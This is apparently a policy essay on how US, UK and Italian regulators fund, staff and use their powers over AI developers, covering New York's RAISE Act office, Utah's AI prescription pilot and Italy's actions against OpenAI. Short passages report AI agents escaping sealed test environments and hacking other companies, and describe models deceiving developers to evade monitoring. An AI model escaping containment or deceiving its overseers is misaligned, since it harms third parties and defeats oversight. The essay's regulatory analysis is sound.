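| Pennsylvania's medical board | Thirteen members, the appointed ones paid $60 a day; income from practitioners | Use the public chatbot, then seek evidence in court |
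| Utah's AI office | Funded by the state's Department of Commerce | Audit companies that apply for relief from a rule |
| EHRC | £17.1 million a year for all equality and human rights work | Demand evidence where it suspects discrimination |
| ICO | Covers personal data across the whole economy | Require a technical report at the company's cost |
| Ofcom | About 100 technology experts and 60 in AI; an estimated 150,000 online services to regulate | Investigate services that the Online Safety Act covers |
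| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in yearly revenue, by legal definition | Use its own staff, logs and unreleased models |

A developer that only just meets the revenue threshold takes in the equivalent of the EHRC's annual budget every two to three weeks, and the largest developers take in far more. But a regulator doesn't have to match a company's resources to check it. A tax inspector can find a false invoice without employing as many accountants as the firm that issued it, and Pennsylvania discovered that a licence number was invalid without needing Character.AI's engineers.

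The gap in resources matters much more when the regulator has to do the same work as the company. A developer with a large legal department can contest every step of a lawsuit, and the regulator has to answer each filing. If the dispute is over whether a model is safe, the regulator may need to repeat expensive tests and recruit people the developer also wants to hire. Ofcom's figures imply about 2,500 services per AI expert, but most of those services will never need an expert's attention. Sixty experts might be plenty for a few well-chosen investigations, if Ofcom can get the evidence.

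### What financial regulators know about AI

The most systematic data on regulators' capacity comes from finance. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators between October 2025 and January 2026. It found that 40% of the firms had reached one of the two most advanced stages of AI adoption, compared with 20% of the regulators. Nearly half of the regulators were still exploring AI or hardly using it.

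Those figures describe how much regulators use AI in their own work, but a bank examiner can ask why a bank refused a loan without using AI. The survey's questions about what information regulators collect are more relevant to supervision. Only 24% of the regulators that answered collected data on how the industry was using AI, and 43% neither did so nor planned to within two years. Only 5% collected data on bias and discrimination in AI systems. While 76% of the firms used OpenAI's models, 18% of regulators tracked firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers. If one of those models developed a serious fault, most of these regulators could not look up which of their banks and insurers relied on it.

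Regulators blamed their slow adoption of AI on a lack of training (48%), talent (47%) and technology or infrastructure (45%). Those in richer countries were about three times as likely as those in poorer ones to have reached an advanced stage of adoption. Many regulators also depend on AI developers, since 48% reported using OpenAI's models. A supervisor could reasonably use such a model to summarise bank filings, but should be warier of using it to assess OpenAI.

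Participation was voluntary, so the sample may over-represent regulators interested in AI, and the answers were self-reported. Only two of the 130 were in North America, so the survey provides almost no evidence about American insurance commissioners. It includes many central banks, which tend to be better funded than a state medical board. If few of them collect basic data on AI, licensing boards probably know even less.

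### New York's office for frontier AI

New York has tried to build capacity to supervise frontier developers specifically by placing oversight in its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The law firm DWT notes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. The department therefore has experience enforcing technical rules against rich companies, though supervising a bank's security is very different from testing a frontier model.

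Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a new office within the department will administer the law. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state only if it has filed a disclosure statement with the office and paid its share of the costs. The statement names the company's major owners and three people who will answer officials' questions. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes.

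The department divides the full cost of administering the law among the large developers in "pro rata shares". The statute doesn't state an amount, or whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or something else.

The office will receive several kinds of information, including a summary from each large developer of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Developers must send these summaries every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule. DWT advises developers to consider asking for a less frequent schedule, which the office would have reason to accept if it were behind with its reading.

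All frontier developers, large or not, must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is fairly narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt as a result. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

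By September, several developers' AI agents had escaped from supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire*. Developers might not have to report such an escape in New York if nobody was hurt and the agent deceived no one. New York's AI oversight office can adopt rules that add reporting requirements. California's equivalent law doesn't give its agency such broad power, according to DWT.

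The RAISE Act is weaker on access because it gives the office no express power to test a model or inspect a developer's records. A developer may black out trade secrets and security details in the documents it publishes. It must keep the full versions for five years, but the Act doesn't expressly entitle the office to see them. New York may therefore have to rely partly on insiders. In September, the attorney general's office publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous or illegal AI development.

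#### Staffing and enforcement

Hochul announced the first full-time hire for the office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) on 21 September 2026, nine months after signing the original Act and a little over three months before enforcement begins. Marc Gilman, the new deputy director, is a technology lawyer who used to head compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. Other department staff may well have been working on DIGIT part-time, since somebody prepared the registration portal that Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) describes as opening on 10 November. But the late hire suggests that guaranteeing an office's funding by law doesn't ensure it will have staff in time.

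DIGIT's own penalties are small. After a hearing, it can charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it, plus any unpaid share of the costs. A full year of these daily penalties would total $365,000, which is less than seven hours of revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year. The attorney general can sue a large developer for the Act's main penalties, which reach $3 million per violation. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists failing to file the disclosure statement among the violations that could lead to such a suit, along with failing to report an incident, misleading the public about catastrophic risk and breaking the company's own safety framework.

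On 17 November, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it and that hiring was under way. The unit will divide its time between the RAISE Act and other work, which includes enforcing other AI safety laws, helping investigators elsewhere in the office and drafting policy proposals.

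The developers' fees may not pay for this unit. The statute has the Department of Financial Services charge developers for the costs of "administering" the Act, which clearly covers the people who read the reports but less clearly covers the attorney general's lawyers. New York could have enough money to find violations but too little to prosecute them. The state could save some work by sharing reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators, as Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*.

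### How far five reviewers would go

A rough calculation helps show what a small office could do. The numbers are invented, except for the intervals that the RAISE Act sets.

Suppose DIGIT has five reviewers who each work 1,600 hours a year after holidays and training. That makes 8,000 hours. Six large developers each release five new or substantially modified frontier models a year, and each release comes with a transparency report that summarises the developer's risk assessments. It takes 200 hours to read one closely, compare it with the company's safety framework, put questions to the developer and write up the result. The reports alone would take

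6 developers × 5 releases × 200 hours = 6,000 hours.

Each year the developers also send 24 quarterly summaries and update six safety frameworks. Each summary takes 40 hours of staff time and each update takes 100, which adds 1,560 hours and brings the total to 7,560. The remaining 440 hours, about eleven weeks of one person's time, would have to cover registration, new rules, the annual report to the legislature and every safety incident. A single incident that occupied three people for a month would take more than 440 hours.

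The result depends heavily on what a review involves. If the team also reran the most important tests, bringing each release to 600 hours, the office would need thirteen people instead of five. If it read only ten reports closely and spent 20 hours on each of the other twenty, the transparency reports would take 2,400 hours and the team could comfortably handle all its work. A sensible office would probably do something like this. It can reduce the risk of skimming most reports by choosing some of the close reviews at random, so that no developer knows which of its reports will get one.

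The Act requires the office to review the incident reports that developers submit, but not their transparency reports. Developers publish the transparency reports on their websites, where academics and journalists can also read them. Incident reports, like the quarterly summaries, are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders can't help review them if the office is short of staff.

The office's reviews would also come after release, because a developer can publish its report on the day it releases the model. Two reviewers working full-time would need two and a half weeks to review it. If three companies released models in the same week, the last review might not be ready until the public had been using the model for more than a month. Hiring more people would shorten the delay, but the office could not finish its review before the public has the model unless developers had to file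 their reports before release.

### Whether fees make the office dependent

Money should be the easiest of these shortages for New York to fix. In the same invented example, thirteen staff at $250,000 each would cost $3.25 million a year. An equal split between six developers would come to about $540,000 each, or roughly 0.1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The EHRC relies on the government for its budget and has no comparable way to pass on the cost of new work.

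An office may go easy on the companies that pay for it. Many sectoral regulators already depend on fees from the people they oversee. Doctors and other practitioners fund Pennsylvania's medical board, for instance, but they are so numerous that no single practitioner's fees matter to its budget. DIGIT will have only a handful of payers, each with a strong interest in the size of its bill and the means to lobby about it.

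Even so, the fee gives a developer less influence than a donation or a contract would. A developer must pay it or lose its right to operate frontier models in the state. The office also doesn't earn more by being lenient or lose money by referring a developer to the attorney general. If one company stopped operating in New York, the department could divide the same costs among the rest. The remaining companies would then have reason to complain that the office was too large, but they would have to complain to the department or the legislature, since the reviewers don't set the fee.

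The legislature could therefore weaken the office without changing the fee rule, for example by capping its spending. A published formula for each company's share would make it harder for one company to negotiate a private discount, and a budget set for several years would protect the office from a sudden cut after an unpopular case. The Act provides for neither, though the office's rulemaking power may be broad enough to let it adopt the formula. Dependence on developers for money also has to be compared with dependence on politicians. The EHRC, for example, takes no fees from AI companies, but its budget has been losing value since 2012.

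Dependence on developers for information worries me more than dependence on their fees.

DIGIT will learn about frontier models mainly from documents that the developers write, and it has a reason to stay on good terms with them if it wants to hear about problems early. Fees can pay for engineers, but they will have little to examine if the developers send only summaries. The legislature could change this at little expense by giving DIGIT the right to read the unredacted records that developers already have to keep.

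## Willingness to act when action is risky

Fees and engineers help a regulator find a violation, but someone still has to decide whether to act. New York's office for frontier AI could conclude that a developer had misled the public and still take no action because the company has better lawyers and friends in the legislature. Whether that decision would be too timid depends on how strong the case was.

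### The enforcement calculation

A case is worth bringing when its expected benefit exceeds everything it is likely to cost:

p × B > c + (1 − p) × L + R

Here p is the chance of winning, B is the benefit of a win (mostly to the public), and c is the cost of running the case. L is the harm a loss would do, for example by setting a precedent that weakens the law. It is multiplied by 1 − p, the chance of losing. R is the expected retaliation, which can follow a win as easily as a loss.

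Suppose a small licensing board and a large national agency are each considering the same suit against a chatbot company.

| | Small board | Large agency |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning (p) | 60% | 60% |
| Benefit of winning (B) | $2 million | $2 million |
| Cost of the case (c) | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| Harm from losing (L) | $1.5 million | $500,000 |
| Expected retaliation (R) | $300,000 | $100,000 |
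| Left side of the inequality | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Right side of the inequality | $1.3 million | $600,000 |

The agency should sue and the board should not, even though the law and the evidence are the same for both. The agency regularly loses cases and carries on, but the board has to hire outside lawyers, and a defeat could discredit it with legislators for years.

Rearranging the inequality shows that a case is worth bringing only if the chance of winning is at least (c + L + R) ÷ (B + L), which is about 63% for the board and 36% for the agency. The board would therefore be prudent to decline this case at a 60% chance of winning. At 30%, the agency should decline too, even if its staff are willing to take risks.

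Now suppose new evidence raises the chance of winning to 80%. The board's expected benefit rises to $1.6 million and its expected costs fall to $1 million, so it should sue. But its members remember a neighbouring board's humiliation in court, and they count a defeat as a $4 million loss and the likely retaliation as a $1 million loss. Those figures raise the expected costs to $2.2 million, so they drop the case, and the public loses an expected $600,000. The board is timid in the sense that it gives L and R more weight than they deserve. Its members may not feel afraid, and may simply have read a long legal memo about everything that could go wrong.

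Board members also have a personal reason to overweight L and R. They would sit through the hostile hearing, while the benefit would go to patients they never meet. A member who gets $60 a day for board business gains little from a famous victory. Much of the benefit may also go to other states, whose boards could cite the ruling without having brought the case. A board that considered only its own interests would therefore bring too few cases even if it estimated every number correctly.

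A regulator can't really put a dollar value on a precedent or a legislator's anger, so the formula is more useful for getting people to say which term is stopping them from acting. If p is low, they need better evidence, and if R is high, they need political protection.

### Timidity, poverty and capture

Capacity enters the calculation through c, but it also limits which cases a board can bring at all. A board with $150,000 can't fund a $400,000 case, even if winning would be worth $10 million. A grant would solve that problem, but it wouldn't help a board that has the money but whose members are afraid of the hearing.

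Regulatory capture is a separate problem from timidity. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries seek out regulation and that regulators mostly end up serving them. Firms organise because each has a lot at stake, while each member of the public has too little at stake to pay attention. A captured regulator puts the industry's interests ahead of the public benefit, B. It would decline a case against its industry even if it were certain to win and nobody could retaliate, whereas a timid regulator would bring that case.

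The effect of capture also depends on which industry has captured the regulator. Occupational licensing was one of Stigler's examples, because he thought it helped practitioners keep competitors out. The industry most likely to capture a medical board is medicine, and doctors may lose business to chatbots, so a captured board might be too eager to act against AI companies. An office whose job is to attract AI companies is more likely to be too lenient with them.

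Outsiders can often see whether a regulator takes small steps, even though its private estimates are hidden from them. For example, it could demand information from the company, send a warning letter or refer the matter to another authority. These steps usually take a few days' work, set no precedent if they fail and give the company less reason to retaliate, so they can be worth taking even when the chance of success is small. If a regulator has plausible evidence of harm and the legal power to take such steps but takes none, neither the work involved nor prudence is a good explanation.

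A regulator's other cases can help show whether it is timid or captured. A timid regulator will pursue small companies in an industry and leave the large ones alone, while a captured one will tend to go easy on the companies it favours, whatever their size.

The test can still mislead. Some information demands are confidential, and many licensing boards have no power to demand anything from a company they don't license. A body can also send letters for years to avoid taking harder action.

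### The Utah medical board and Doctronic

The clearest public dispute so far over whether to stop a medical AI system was between two parts of Utah's state government. It concerned Doctronic, a start-up rather than a frontier developer. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (6 January 2026) announced the country's first state-approved programme to let an AI system legally take part in decisions on renewing prescriptions. Patients pick a medicine from a list of about 190, answer questions about their health and pay $4.

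Alan Smith, chair of the state's medical board, said that he and his colleagues learned of the programme from the news (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked in a letter for the programme to be suspended immediately "pending further discussion" (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that a refill is a clinical decision because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and ask whether the medicine still works, and that patients who keep refilling without that check may stay on the wrong treatment for years. Smith later gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. In the letter, the members also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty to have medical professionals review such proposals.

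The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), signed by the heads of the licensing division and the AI office, described the board as advisory. A footnote added that letters of this kind "may only come out of public meetings", and that doing board business outside them sidestepped the state's open-meetings law.

#### The case for continuing

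The state defended the pilot mainly on safety grounds. In the first phase, a licensed physician had to approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. In the second phase, clinicians would review prescriptions soon after the system issued them, and in the third they would check a random sample. The system could not start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and it had to pass complicated cases to a physician. Doctronic had to report every month, and the AI office could cancel the pilot. The state also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it had adopted many of their changes.

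Some of this had independent support. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a health law professor who is also on the state's list of advisers, said that most of the medicines were low risk, but warned that one approved use of AI tends to lead quickly to many more. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

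Stopping the pilot could also have harmed patients, since some people go without medicine when they can't get a timely renewal. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medication. By the company's own account, only about 30% of that problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, and expired refills are just one such difficulty.

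The benefit of suspending the pilot in April was fairly small, because a doctor was already checking every renewal. The board's objections were much stronger against the later phases. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed that they were safe. This was a better target, because the state could not have answered by pointing to the doctors in phase one.

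#### Whose interests were at stake

The state was less convincing about its own neutrality. It replied that Utah does not "promote any private company", three and a half months after announcing a groundbreaking partnership with one. Officials who have publicly celebrated a pilot have a reason to want it to succeed, though this isn't evidence of corruption. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) argued that the AI office was not a medical licensing authority and should defer to the board on medicine.

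The board's motives are also open to question. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank whose template bills would license AI medical services, told Perrone that the resistance came mainly from health workers' economic fears. All 11 people who signed the letter were doctors or physician assistants, and neither of the board's two public members signed. That fits Meier's explanation, but it fits just as well if clinicians know more about what goes wrong with refills.

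The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 21 May slightly weaken the case that the board acted purely out of self-interest. After officials explained the open-meetings law, a physician assistant on the board asked whether it could vote on the letter immediately. The board ratified the letter unanimously, with both public members present. The state's procedural objection had delayed the board's formal position by a month.

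The Utah board was willing to act despite the risk, but it had no power to stop anything. It contradicted the department it advises and, after being rebuked, repeated its position on the record. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that Smith had to ask at the June meeting whether the board had the authority even to propose a working group.

The AI office had the power to stop the pilot, and its refusal to do so doesn't seem to have come from fear of Doctronic. It was already taking some less drastic steps. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, lists outside validation of Doctronic's data and clearer terms on liability among the changes. Officials also took several medicines off the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. The worry about the office, if there is one, is that it had become too attached to the project, which is closer to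 capture than to fear.

#### What has happened since

The board eventually got much of the consultation it wanted. The AI office and the board set up a joint working group, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase.

Both sides could cite results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two supported renewal 97% of the time. The 97% figure is generous because it counts a case as agreement even when the two physicians disagreed. When the system declined to renew, physicians thought it overly cautious in 31% of cases. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians,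 and the sample was small. The American College of Physicians also objected that agreement rates can't show whether a system is safe without a doctor, since they may miss rare but serious mistakes.

Later data suggest that the pilot was less automatic than its publicity implied. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests from January to September, according to figures published by Utah public radio and repeated in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The state can present this as caution, while the board can say it shows how often a refill needs a person.

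In October, Utah added three more pilots. One lets Nolla Health's system issue initial prescriptions for acne treatments, though physicians must approve them for the first 100 patients. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that Nolla says it worked with the medical board before launch. The board was therefore involved from the start this time, but the programme goes further than the one it had asked the state to suspend. The same article quotes Sara Gerke, a law professor, who asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review. A state can't waive federal law, so anyone who doubts these pilots can still refer them to the FDA, although the agency has so far taken a hands-off approach.

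On 24 November the AI office and a state legislator published a draft bill that would give the doctors some of what they had asked for. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that, under the bill, checking a sample of outputs, or checking them after they reach the patient, would not count as meaningful review. Systems checked only in these ways would need an agreement with the state to operate, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability.

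The draft would also let patients sue whoever controls such a system as if they were a health care provider. That includes the developer and anyone with the practical ability to disable it. A frontier developer that can cut off the model inside a medical app might be covered. The bill has no number yet, and the office says its text is "not set in stone". Nobody has shown how much the board's letter contributed to the draft.

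### Antitrust risk for boards of practitioners

Meier's suspicion about doctors' motives has a counterpart in antitrust law, which gives medical boards a real reason for caution. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a board on which practising dentists held six of the eight seats. Beauty salons and mall kiosks had begun whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about prices and seldom about injuries. The board sent at least 47 letters telling the competitors to stop and warning that unlicensed dentistry was a crime. The competitors stopped, and the Federal Trade Commission accused the board of breaking antitrust law.

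Federal antitrust law generally exempts what a state does as a sovereign, and the board claimed that exemption. The Court rejected the claim six to three. When people active in a profession control the board that regulates it, the board is exempt only if the state actively supervises its decisions. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not be a competitor in the same market.

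A letter from a medical board ordering a cheap health chatbot to shut down would resemble the dentists' letters closely enough to put the board at legal risk. Technology companies have used the ruling too. In 2015 the telehealth company Teladoc sued the Texas Medical Board over a rule that restricted prescribing without a face-to-face examination. A federal judge blocked the rule within weeks and later refused to dismiss the case. Teladoc dropped the suit after Texas passed a law in 2017 that allowed doctors to treat new patients remotely. A frontier developer could afford such a case far more easily than Teladoc could.

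Antitrust risk makes a regulator's willingness to act harder to judge. A warning letter is normally one of the easiest steps a regulator can take, but for a board of practitioners it may be riskier than going to court. In guidance issued after the ruling, the trade commission's staff said that suing generally doesn't create antitrust liability unless the suit is a sham. In a lawsuit, a judge with no stake in the market decides whether the competitor must stop. A board that sues, as Pennsylvania's did over Character.AI's false medical credentials, therefore takes much less antitrust risk than one that issues its own orders.

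Losing the exemption also doesn't mean a board has broken the law. The company still has to prove an unreasonable restraint on competition. That would be difficult if the board had only stopped a chatbot from inventing a licence number, because consumers gain nothing from competition in false credentials. The company would have a better case if the board tried to ban all medical answers from chatbots, because the ban would remove a cheap alternative to seeing a doctor.

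The enforcement calculation can help estimate how much caution is warranted. Suppose the small board thinks there is a 5% chance that its suit will provoke an antitrust case costing $2 million, which adds $100,000 to R. The board's case with an 80% chance of success is still easily worth bringing, at $1.6 million against $1.1 million. In a marginal case the extra $100,000 could matter, and it might be sensible to ask a state official to review the plan first. Utah's board has less to fear than most, because it only made a recommendation and state officials made the decision. Regulators that practitioners don't control, including insurance commissioners and Utah's AI office, can't use the ruling as an excuse for caution.

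### Italy's actions against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, took far bigger risks than any of these boards when it acted against OpenAI, a frontier developer. In February 2023, it had blocked the companion chatbot Replika from using Italians' data. The next month, it temporarily banned ChatGPT with immediate effect, before completing an investigation. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, and a deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, publicly called the order disproportionate.

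The Garante kept its ban on ChatGPT in place and in April published conditions for lifting it. OpenAI restored the service at the end of the month after meeting several of them. The company showed users a clearer privacy notice, asked Italians to confirm their age, and gave people in the EU a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. Europe's data protection authorities also set up a joint task force on ChatGPT.

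The Garante's members risked less by annoying politicians than most regulators do, because they serve only one term and cannot be reappointed. This lowers R, so they did not need unusual courage to act.

The order also shows that the enforcement calculation leaves out the benefit a regulator can get from acting, whether or not it wins. The Garante got changes from OpenAI within a month, long before any court had considered the merits. If A is this benefit, the left side should be A + p × B. This benefit can be large for a regulator with the power to issue urgent orders, so it may be right to act even when it isn't confident of winning.

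The €15 million fine, which came with an order to run a six-month public information campaign, is harder to defend on the same reasoning. OpenAI called it disproportionate, at nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the relevant period. The Garante could have sent the whole file to Ireland, as other national authorities did, but it kept the part that the court in Rome later ruled belonged in Ireland.

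The fine may still have been a reasonable risk despite that defeat. The Garante had a serious legal argument for keeping the case, and handing everything over risked leaving any past violations unpunished for years. But p was doubtful, and A was small because OpenAI had already made its main changes. The defeat also did damage, because it gave other developers a court ruling to cite if they open a European office in the middle of an investigation.

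The Garante can still act against companies based in Ireland after the ruling, but only in urgent cases. Under the GDPR's urgency procedure, an authority that isn't in charge of a case can impose provisional measures in its own country for up to three months if people's rights need urgent protection. The Garante could use this procedure to issue another temporary order against ChatGPT like the one that worked in 2023.

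## Guidance in place of binding rules

Few regulators have given a frontier developer an order like the Garante's. Regulators worried about AI usually publish guidance instead, which costs little and is hard to challenge successfully in court. How fairly critics can call this a retreat depends partly on the document, because texts called "guidance" have very different legal effects.

### Four instruments

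If a bar association has published only advice, such as a tip sheet recommending a second database for checking citations, a lawyer who files an AI-drafted brief without checking the cases it cites can ignore that advice without penalty.

Instead of making a binding rule, a state bar may issue an official reading of existing law. Alabama's bar did so in an opinion that creates no new duties but explains how the old ones apply to AI (National Law Review, *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers*, 2026). If a lawyer cites a case that turns out not to exist, the bar can discipline her for misleading the court but not for ignoring the opinion. She will still struggle to argue that she didn't know the duty covered AI.

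A statutory code has more force. Legislation requires a regulator to write it and gives it some legal weight. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, for example, a service that follows Ofcom's codes counts as having met the duties they cover. A service can choose other measures but must be able to show that they meet the same duties.

Breaking a binding rule is enough for a penalty. California's AB 489, the law against chatbots that pose as licensed clinicians, works this way.

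Advice and official readings are both soft guidance, since no regulator can penalise anyone just for ignoring them. But a document's title doesn't always show which of the four kinds it is. The Gambling Commission's bulletins on AI look like ordinary advice, but Bird & Bird point out that a licence condition requires operators to take the commission's guidelines into account in their policies, so an operator that ignores them puts its licence at risk.

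The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would, despite its title, change only the comments to six rules. In California, the comments explain the rules but are not a basis for discipline, so a lawyer who cited an invented case would face the same charge as before.

### Guidance for doctors and lawyers

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) supports 69 American medical boards but doesn't license or discipline anyone itself. In April 2024, its members adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. The document starts from the position that boards regulate doctors, not the tools doctors use, so a doctor who relies on AI is responsible for any harm.

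In practice, a doctor should be able to give a reason for following or rejecting an AI recommendation. A doctor who simply follows the software may fall below the standard of care even if the patient recovers. The FSMB would still allow algorithms too complex for anyone to explain step by step, as long as the doctor can reasonably interpret the result. Doctors should also tell patients when they use AI and get consent before entering patients' data into it.

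The FSMB asks much less of developers. It asks them to protect patient data, help doctors judge when a tool is suitable, and design tools that a medical board can audit. The last request would be valuable if developers met it, because a board could then examine the software as well as the doctor's notes. But the FSMB attached no penalty to these requests and had no power to attach one.

The American Bar Association, a voluntary body that writes model conduct rules for states to adopt, took a similar approach in July 2024 with Formal Opinion 512, an official reading of those rules. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand roughly what an AI tool can and can't do, and check its output as carefully as the task requires. They need a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type. They generally can't bill a client for time spent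 learning to use AI tools. The opinion advises lawyers to read a product's terms of use but places no duty on the company that wrote them.

State versions have since become more specific. In February 2026 Oregon's bar considered whether law firms may let AI agents, which act with little human direction, deal with prospective clients on their own. Its answer was "Yes, qualified", according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026). The Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026) describes an ethics committee's proposed opinion on when a lawyer must report an opponent who files unchecked AI output. The longest recent document is probably the New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is 96 pages long and covers topics from bias to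 recording client conversations.

All of these address the lawyer's conduct. A proposed California comment on confidentiality may come closest to reaching the developer, because it tells lawyers to consider whether a tool keeps their data or uses it for training. A developer that wants law firms as customers would then have a commercial reason to sell a version that does neither. Insurance regulators likewise addressed their model bulletin on AI to insurers, not developers.

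### What British regulators have published and enforced

Britain has no general AI law and relies on existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields. The table, based mainly on Bird & Bird's survey, shows how eight of them had used their powers by early 2026.

| Regulator | Guidance and plans on AI | Enforcement involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| ICO (personal data) | Reports on new uses of AI; a statutory code in preparation | Investigated Snap's chatbot; won a 2025 appeal in its case against Clearview AI, a face-recognition company |
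| Ofcom (communications) | How the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots | Fined the operator of a "nudification" site; opened an investigation over the Grok chatbot on X |
| Competition and Markets Authority | Papers on AI models and partnerships | Five merger investigations, none of which blocked a deal |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | How existing rules apply; a statutory code planned with the ICO | None |
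| Ofgem (energy) | Ethical use of AI by energy companies | None |
| MHRA (medicines and devices) | How device rules apply to AI; reforms under way | None listed |
| Civil Aviation Authority | Little new since March 2025 | None found |
| EHRC (equality) | How public bodies should assess AI | Backed an Uber Eats driver's case over facial recognition |

Bird & Bird says that the ICO, the FCA and Ofcom have avoided enforcement. That is true of the FCA but hard to reconcile with the cases the firm itself lists for the ICO and Ofcom. However, most of those cases concern companies far smaller than a frontier developer. In one, the operator of a nudification site was fined for failing to check users' ages, a failure that isn't specific to AI.

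The FCA has chosen guidance most openly. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, has told financial firms that when AI projects go wrong, it will pursue them only over "egregious failures that are not dealt with". In May 2026 the FCA joined the Bank of England and the Treasury in a statement on the danger frontier models pose to banks' cybersecurity. Cooley's *Busy Week for AI* (2026) notes that the statement adds no new requirements. In it, the three bodies tell banks to prepare for attacks but ask nothing of the companies whose models might make those attacks easier.

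#### Ofcom's plan for 2026–27

Ofcom (2026) published its annual AI plan on 4 June, after the government asked regulators to show how they were supporting growth. Ofcom says it has "a bias against intervention" but is willing to act promptly when it has to. Companies in its sectors can deploy AI without asking for its approval.

Most of Ofcom's plan is research. The regulator will study how people come to trust chatbots, what AI companions mean for online safety, and how telecoms companies use AI with their customers. Of its nine commitments on online safety, only one is to take action against companies that break the Online Safety Act, including over sexual deepfakes and synthetic images of child abuse. Another is to prepare for powers that Parliament is adding through new legislation. The plans for telecoms, broadcasting, radio spectrum and post include no enforcement.

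When Ofcom addresses AI developers, it offers polite, non-binding advice. A discussion paper on deepfakes lists about a dozen measures that companies could use now, some of them suited to the developers of AI models. Ofcom writes that it hopes developers will "bear our findings in mind". However, Ofcom has also used the same research to draft a statutory code on fraudulent advertising, so non-binding papers can be an early step towards measures with more legal force.

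Ofcom says it was the first national regulator to open a formal investigation over Grok. It had the authority to do so because the Online Safety Act covers X, the social network where people were using Grok to make sexualised images. Days after the investigation opened in January 2026, X announced limits on editing pictures of real people. Other governments were also threatening the company, so the change can't be attributed to Ofcom alone. But X had far more reason to respond to an investigation that could end in a large fine than to a discussion paper.

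### Whether guidance is a retreat

The case against guidance has three premises: the regulator could have made a binding rule, its guidance does not change the developer's conduct, and it chose guidance out of fear or weakness. Public Citizen (2026) and ten other organisations came close to stating the second premise when they objected, in a July letter to the FSMB, that clinicians remain liable for mistakes while AI companies "seek to avoid equivalent accountability".

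#### Who could have made a rule

The FSMB couldn't have issued binding rules, because it has no authority over doctors or developers. The ABA couldn't have either, because its model rules bind nobody until a state adopts them. California's bar can propose changes to its conduct rules, but the state's supreme court has to adopt them, according to the State Bar of California's *Board Recommends NextGen Uniform Bar Exam*.

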